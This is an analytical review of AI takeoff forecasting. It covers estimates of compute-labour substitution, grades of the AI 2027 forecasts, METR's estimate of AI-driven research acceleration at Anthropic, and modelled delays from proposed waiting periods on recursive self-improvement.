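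The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while self-improving AI would change it by many orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to distrust a ceiling on AI progress calculated from factory data, but it doesn't support any particular alternative. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites eight AI researchers who guessed that making every employee as good as the best would speed up progress sixfold. He also points out that estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because people reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, and fast-thinking AIs might do that in days or weeks. Finally, he finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible, because unlimited AI labour could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones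 early. This last argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

Davidson's best argument is that research needs experiments, and better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Suppose a doubling of software efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments that the same chips can run. Then neither input holds back the other, whatever the elasticity. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are nearly as big as the largest training runs, which don't shrink in computing power because companies use the efficiency gains to train larger models. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing power for ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.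 This is strong evidence against a strict limit, but weaker evidence against a partial one because the number of researchers was growing over the same years.

Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and he expects the choice within that range to make little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, however, the results for the two values already differ threefold at 1,000 times the labour. He puts the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%, defining one as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. He isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree about the final answer, and his estimate is compatible with calling a software explosion unlikely.

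### What AI companies' spending shows

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate the elasticity, σ, using data from AI companies instead of factories. In its model, an intelligence explosion happens if σ is above 1 and returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, it happens only if software improvements become easier to find as software gets better. In that case human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

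Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. As computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use more of it per employee, and the size of the response gives the elasticity:

ln(K / H) = constant + σ × ln(w / p)

K is computing power for research, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and p is the price of computing power. Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and the price of computing power from chip rental rates. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. They based this on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on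 research computing as on training in 2024.

They estimated the elasticity in two ways. In the baseline version, the input to research is computing power itself. In the "frontier experiments" version, the input is the number of experiments as large as the company's biggest training runs, so each experiment needs more computing power as those runs grow.

| Data or method | σ, computing power | σ, frontier experiments |
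|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The main estimates have standard errors of 0.34 and 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

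Both versions use the same data, which show a growing share of spending going to computing power rather than wages. The price of a calculation fell steeply relative to wages over the decade. Companies responded by buying so much more computing power per employee that its share of spending rose, as they would if computing power could replace people. But training runs grew faster than calculations became cheaper, so the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent relatively more on experiments, as they would if they needed both experiments and researchers' time. If they could have replaced experiments with researchers' time, they would have spent relatively less on experiments.

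Neither version is convincing. If the baseline were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, but Whitfill and Wu point out that the estimate changes enormously. The frontier version has a worse data problem. Because they set research computing at a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, and training compute appears on both sides of the equation. The equation's fit (it accounts for 98% of the variation) is therefore partly built in. Whitfill and Wu also describe their checks as qualitatively similar, but the baseline is less stable than that implies. When computing prices are calculated differently, σ falls to 0.89, which implies complements and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about 300-fold. With a standard error of 0.10, this estimate doesn't rule out substitutes either.

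It may also be impossible to estimate the elasticity from prices. The method assumes that each company could buy the mix of staff and chips it wanted at the going price. If a company couldn't get enough chips or hire quickly enough, its mix would reflect the shortage rather than its preference. Nvidia dominates the chip market, and large buyers may not pay the rental rate. Causation could also run the other way, with better equipment making researchers more valuable and raising their wages. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wages for skilled workers. The correction made little difference, but in a city full of AI companies those wages may respond to the same boom.

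Rental rates also leave out improvements in algorithms, which made each calculation more useful. Including them would make the price of useful computing power fall faster than the data show, and would pull the baseline estimate down towards 1. The method also treats all employees as alike, so it doesn't account for AIs that think faster or better than people. Nearly everything in the data grew together over the decade, which leaves little independent variation for a regression.

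### From returns to a speed

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model covers hardware, spending and the gradual automation of research. The model he built with Houlden holds hardware constant and follows software after AI has taken over all AI research. At the start, 30 AIs of equal ability take over from each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, which rules out a ceiling from the outset. The results depend mainly on three uncertain inputs:

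- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast when these AIs start work, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research.** The median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.
- **The room for improvement.** Software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

They reached their median for r by applying a series of judgements to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled it because more efficient training also produces smarter models, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer grow, then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer design algorithms for ever larger hardware, and finally to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software improves.

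Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, cut r by much more than Davidson and Houlden did to account for the lack of growth in computing power. They estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending. If the elasticity is 1, increasing labour alone contributes only a third as much as increasing both inputs equally, and all their estimates of r fall below 1. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter at this step, because the number of experiments at the largest scale had not been growing. If they had cut it by two thirds and kept the remaining steps, their median would be about 0.5. Their choice of 1.2 therefore depends, like Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, on the unsettled question of which experiments matter.

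In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, AI makes more than three years of progress within one year about 60% of the time, and more than ten years of progress about 20% of the time. They estimate a roughly 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

Progress in the first year depends on the initial speed-up as well as on whether r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so software alone would have to advance by six years' worth at its recent pace to produce three years' worth of overall progress. At eight times the recent pace, that takes nine months with no acceleration. With their middle values for the other settings, and ignoring the limits on software, it takes about six months if r is 1.2 and two and a half years if r is 0.7. If the initial speed-up is only twofold, it takes three years at a constant speed. The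 initial speed-up is therefore at least as important as r, and the evidence for it is no better. That evidence comes largely from asking AI researchers to imagine the situation, and the five in one survey gave answers from 2-fold to 20-fold for AI progress as a whole.

### Efficiency and capability

Davidson and Houlden's model measures software by a single number, so in the model enough copies of a weak AI are as good as a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects that no number of first-year students would do better AI research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) replaces the single number with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it gets done per unit of computing power on those tasks.

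Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster and then waits for people to do theirs. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. The loop keeps accelerating only if both of these ratios are above 1:

efficiency returns = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort)

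In these formulas, σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, and it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu's model almost rules out an explosion in that case, because the scarce input is computing power for experiments and its supply is fixed. In Tadepalli's model, the scarce input is human labour, and the share of tasks that need it keeps shrinking, although it never reaches zero (as in Kwa's timelines model). A low elasticity therefore makes the capability condition harder to meet but doesn't by itself rule out an explosion.

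Tadepalli then estimated both ratios from recent trends. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07 (the ratio of their logarithms). For capability, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizon trend with the lengths of METR's tasks, and calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. Counting only the part of the trend that comes from software, Tadepalli got capability returns of 3.45. The 60% figure rests on just 15 tasks longer than four hours, but the capability returns stay above 1 even at the lowest value in Tadepalli's range for task lengths, if the other inputs stay at their central values.

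Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 Monte Carlo draws. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the draws come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The efficiency returns were the lower of the two ratios in 80% of draws, a more stable result than the 49%. This result implies that impressive growth in the range of tasks AI can do is weak evidence of an approaching explosion unless AI is also becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance.

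Uncertainty about how fast efficiency grows accounts for 45% of the variation in whether a draw produces an explosion, more than all the other inputs together. Tadepalli averaged four sources, whose estimates range from 9% growth a year to more than a tripling each year. Used alone, the lowest estimate would give efficiency returns of 0.1 and the highest 1.4. Tadepalli also calculates that a regulator could prevent an explosion in the model by lowering efficiency returns about 6% from their central value, but the sources differ too much for any regulator to tell whether returns had fallen by that much.

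Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out computing power for experiments, so Epoch AI's objection remains unanswered. The upper end of the range for research effort counts experiments as an input, and using it lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80, which gives some idea of how much the omission matters. The model also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person could, which might push the result the other way.

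### Measurements that would separate the models

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have got most of what they can from existing data, and they want experiments. One proposal is to randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and count the useful improvements each finds. To estimate the elasticity, the organisers would also have to vary the amount of labour. If extra labour helps teams with small budgets much less than teams with large ones, computing power and labour are complements.

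A second proposal is to test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, experiments can need less computing power as software improves, and Davidson's best argument holds. If they don't, Whitfill and Wu's frontier version is closer to the truth. The existing evidence is mixed. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But one of Tadepalli's four sources attributed nearly all of the efficiency gains it could explain between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefit depends on scale, and only a 2.6-fold gain to changes that help equally at every scale. Ho and Whitfill would also measure how much progress comes from better data and how much from better algorithms.

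Some of the missing numbers already exist inside AI companies. Yearly figures for how much computing power each company uses for research and for training would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption of a constant third. Tadepalli would prioritize tracking how much computing power the best models need to reach a fixed level of performance, and how that amount responds to research effort. These figures could show whether the efficiency returns are clearly above or below 1, but not whether experiments impose a ceiling.

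A trial with human researchers might not show that either. Ten times the labour makes research 2.8 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 3.2 times as fast if ρ is zero, and a small trial would probably miss that difference. An AI company could test a larger increase by giving a thousand times as many AI researchers the same experiment budget. Research would then be about 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and about 32 times as fast if ρ is zero. Only a few companies have enough computing power to run this test at the scale of their largest models.

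## How well have the forecasts matched what happened?

The most important events in these models are still to come, but the forecasters also made predictions about 2025 and 2026, which people have begun to check.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to make the *AI 2027* scenario as concrete and quantitative as they could. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They used a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario, so 0.5 means that progress takes twice as long as predicted. In the scenario, for example, the top valuations of AI companies reached $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion by October, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

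When they averaged by category, they found that progress ran at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, and they gave about 65% as the overall result. When they counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but they trust those figures less.

The results varied a lot by subject. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose only from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. AI's contribution to software research also seemed to be behind schedule, mainly because the graders had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the widely shared graph that contained an error.

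Later data raised the grade to about 75% in July 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%.

The grade can be turned into dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It would start around October 2027 at 70% of the pace and around March 2027 at 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for this moved their February range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

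A grade below 100% doesn't prove that the forecasters expected powerful AI too soon. They have explained that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Forecasters who put substantial probability on much later years should expect events to lag behind their most likely scenario more often than not.

### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by several groups, and some by Todd, with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd estimates that anyone who read the leaders'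 "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
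| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread the logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

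Todd selected and judged the forecasts, including his own, so the ranking of the groups is rough. The misses also aren't independent, because benchmark scores, time horizons and probably revenue all depended on whether the faster trend would continue. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet, but they misjudged what AI could do and what customers would pay for it.

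### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

The central claim of a takeoff model is that AI will speed up AI research, which benchmarks and revenue don't directly test. The best evidence on that claim so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

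Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score calculated from many benchmarks. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the score grew by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. METR estimated the ratio of the later growth rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about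 equally well. When METR included other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

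Outsiders can't check these judgements. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. The redactions cover the evidence for ruling out training compute and the reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Even people at METR and Anthropic who saw the full evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

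The public data can be interpreted in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores for released models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at the old rate. Scores for unreleased models make that hard to believe. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well.

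*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread, offers a more serious alternative in response to METR's findings. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody attributed that change to AI doing research, because AI agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in this way until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit later. METR's guess of 80% implies that this delayed benefit is not the main cause of the present pace, but METR's reasons are redacted.

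Other evidence does support a large effect. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2x and that METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

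For AI to double overall progress, it would also have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a reading of METR's public report, estimates that software would have to improve two to three times as fast, because it is only one source of progress. If experiments and labour matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1 (ρ = 0), the labour speed-up has to be the square of that, or about 4 to 9. Improvements also get harder to find as research goes faster, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to 10. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 in informal polls, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. The elasticity is disputed, and if ρ is −0.5, the range of 4 to 9 becomes 6 to 42.

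### A forecast that gave this less than a 4% chance

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the report implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. This is roughly the original pace plus 80% of the extra pace (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Applying the same share to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 would give a speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.6.

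Their latest forecasts were less than three months old. In Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive of them, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had been less than 4%. The new figure was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. A company would choose this AI over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now expected one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much.

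They got new dates from the old model by keeping its equations and input distributions and discarding every run that didn't match METR's estimate. They also tried several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
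| Growth in AI's contribution to software research per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

A toy model by Tom Davidson also pointed to 2027, on the condition that software alone can drive an intelligence explosion.

Filtering runs in this way is legitimate if the model's structure is right. The remaining runs have the input values that best explain what happened, and their forecasts follow from those values. But a result that the model gave less than a 4% chance is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the model's structure, and thought that some other structure would have given the same result a 25% chance. After seeing the result, the forecaster should be only 39% confident in the model (0.8 × 0.04 against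 0.2 × 0.25). The February date covers only that 39%, because the filtered runs can't represent the other structures.

The surviving runs may also match for the wrong reason. In the median surviving run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If something else caused the speed-up at Anthropic and its AI lacked that taste, there is no reason to trust that run's forecast for 2027. The filter also uses 1.7 as if it were a measurement, although that number combines an uncertain ratio with a guess about AI's share. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

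Besides the filtered runs, the forecasters used simpler methods that avoid some of the model's assumptions. But several of those methods use data from Anthropic, as METR's estimate does, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks. Most of them also leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make the dates earlier.

The forecasters looked for the cause of the miss in both the input values and the equations, but called the work highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One possible cause is a December 2025 change in the equations, which reduced AI's early effect on research and moved the forecast date about two years later. METR's estimate suggests that the new equations made this effect too small.

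Some readers thought the revision went too far. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. It also calls much of the revision overdue, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing a faster pace for months.

### The fall in pretraining loss

A second sign of acceleration came later in November, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI published the losses to encourage safety standards that companies could share.

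*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits pretraining loss with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that point and by about 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast.

The timing does not show that AI caused the fall. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released a model around March 2026 that its president described as two years of research arriving at once. A backlog of ordinary human research and unused computing power could produce a steep fall for a while. If that account is right, the fall should level off as OpenAI uses up the backlog, whereas a fall driven by AI should continue or steepen.

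Models with similar loss can also differ in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

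In this case the mismatch is reversed, because loss broke its trend while two broad capability indices did not. METR's researchers hypothesize that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone tests this, the loss data are weak support for METR's estimate at Anthropic, which measures a different quantity at a different company.

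### Why older data can't settle it

One way to test a model is to give it data up to some past year and see whether it predicts the next few years. This works for simple trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data on four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

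Comparing models with past data shows which curve has fitted best, but not whether the same cause will keep operating. As Kwa pointed out, AI automated very little AI research before 2025, so a model in which AI speeds up its own development and a model without that feedback can match the same history but give different forecasts for 2027. Modellers also know the history when they choose their equations, so a good fit to old data is partly a result of that choice. Forecasts published before the events avoid this problem, but the AI Futures Project now revises its forecasts every few months, which leaves little time to test any one version.

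*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated METR's time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that treats all doublings of the time horizon alike could therefore fit past data well or badly because of where the AIs of the time were on this uneven scale.

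The doubling time in METR's time horizon trend holds up better. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically off. The current doubling time is therefore a fairly safe input to the timelines models, but the number of doublings still to go is less certain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that new measurements are also becoming harder to make.

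### Do the errors point one way?

Since 2024, most errors in forecasting what AI can do have been underestimates of how fast it would improve. Todd found this for nearly every group, the AI Futures Project reported it for coding in April 2026, and METR's estimate produced a larger surprise in November. Even Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project uses, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra's 2020 forecast also underestimated the pace of improvement.

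Some forecasts, however, overestimated progress. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its measures. Forecasters in a separate survey expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but it scored 81%. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also be too high.

The pattern is a good reason to take early dates seriously, but not to apply a fixed correction, such as taking two years off every forecast. Many of the misses share one cause, the arrival of reasoning models, so there are far fewer independent tests than misses. The latest error can also be misleading. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project corrected its model and moved its dates later, but within a year they were earlier than before.

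## How much delay do models expect from waiting periods and training pauses?

Modellers can estimate how much a policy would delay AI by running a takeoff model with and without the policy and comparing the dates when AI reaches some milestone. Many errors affect both runs alike, so the gap between the two dates can be more reliable than either date. But an error about how much AI speeds up AI research doesn't cancel out if the policy works by limiting that speed-up. In late 2026, the head of Anthropic proposed a policy of this kind, and modellers published estimates of its effect within days.

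### The proposal and Anthropic's commitment

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time making AI systems safe.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation based on five principles. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

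Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The company may not use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training, according to the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Its other research continues during the delay.

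### The estimates

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would fully automate AI research, and for an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's latest takeoff model to a later milestone, superintelligence.

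| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The two sets of figures are consistent if the 3.5 months refers to the 60-day wait. That wait would then delay the automation of white-collar work by about 106 days and superintelligence by 126, while the 14-day wait delays them by about 28 and 37 days. Both waits delay superintelligence, the later milestone, somewhat more. Both sets of figures come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the model is right.

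Lifland assumed that the 60 to 90 day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement to a model, and called this assumption generous. The figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland describes both delays from the longer wait as highly uncertain. The project's policy explorer is a web page that shows how AI might progress under a chosen policy. It displays a single trajectory, so it's better for seeing how a policy works than for judging how uncertain the delay is.

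The six-week pretraining delay has much less effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The delay happens once, and research continues throughout, so the delayed training run can use whatever researchers learn in the meantime.

### Why the delay differs from the wait

A 60-day wait can delay one milestone by two months and another by four. Suppose a company has just trained a new AI. The company's researchers could build the next model in four months with the new AI's help, but would need five months with the previous AI.

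During a 2-month wait, they keep working with the previous AI and complete 2/5 of the next model. Then they switch to the newest AI and finish the other 3/5 in 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 months. The next model takes 4.4 months instead of 4, a delay of 0.4 months. If the previous AI would need 8 months for the whole model instead of 5, they complete only a quarter of it during the wait, and the rest takes 3 months. The total is then 5 months, so the wait adds 1 month.

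As long as the wait ends before the next model is finished, the rule is:

delay = wait × (1 − time needed with the newest AI / time needed with the previous AI)

The next model also has a waiting period, and the delays add up. The table covers five successive models, with a 2-month wait after each. In the slower case, each AI makes research 1.25 times as fast as the previous one did, so work that took 5 months takes 4. In the faster case, each AI makes research twice as fast, so work that took 8 months takes 4.

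| Model | Slower case: arrival without and with the wait | Delay | Faster case: arrival without and with the wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 and 4.4 months | 0.4 | 4.0 and 5.0 months | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7.2 and 8.0 | 0.8 | 6.0 and 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 9.8 and 11.0 | 1.2 | 7.0 and 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 11.8 and 13.4 | 1.6 | 7.5 and 11.0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 13.4 and 15.4 | 2.0 | 7.75 and 12.0 | 4.25 |

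In the slower case, each wait adds 0.4 months. In the faster case, building a model soon takes less time than the wait. When the researchers start on model 5, they can't yet use model 3 or model 4, so they have to use model 2. Work that would take them a week with model 4 takes a month.

By the fifth model, the total delay in the faster case is more than twice the length of a single wait. Later milestones come after more waits, so superintelligence is delayed more than the automation of AI research. The delays are still modest because the researchers always have another AI to use. Gould and Bostock explain their result the same way, saying that research continues with the best model already deployed, which is only slightly behind.

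The wait delays the fifth model more in the faster case, but the model still arrives after 12 months, sooner than it would in the slower case with no wait.

### The ranking and the number of days

By these estimates, the 60 to 90 day wait delays AI most, followed by the 14-day wait and then the pretraining delay. A model is hardly needed to rank the two waits, since a longer version of the same rule should cause at least as much delay as a shorter one.

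The second part depends on Anthropic keeping its promise for model after model. Lifland's figures for the 14-day wait assume that developers keep to it throughout takeoff, but Anthropic calls it an experiment. By the formula above, a single 14-day wait adds 2.8 days of delay in the slower case and 7 in the faster one. If Anthropic dropped the rule after one model, the wait might therefore achieve no more than the pretraining delay, and the ranking would not hold.

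Capping the share of computing power that companies use for capabilities research might cause a longer delay than any of these rules. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap of 15%, compared with 64% in its example of a company today. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, but they say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

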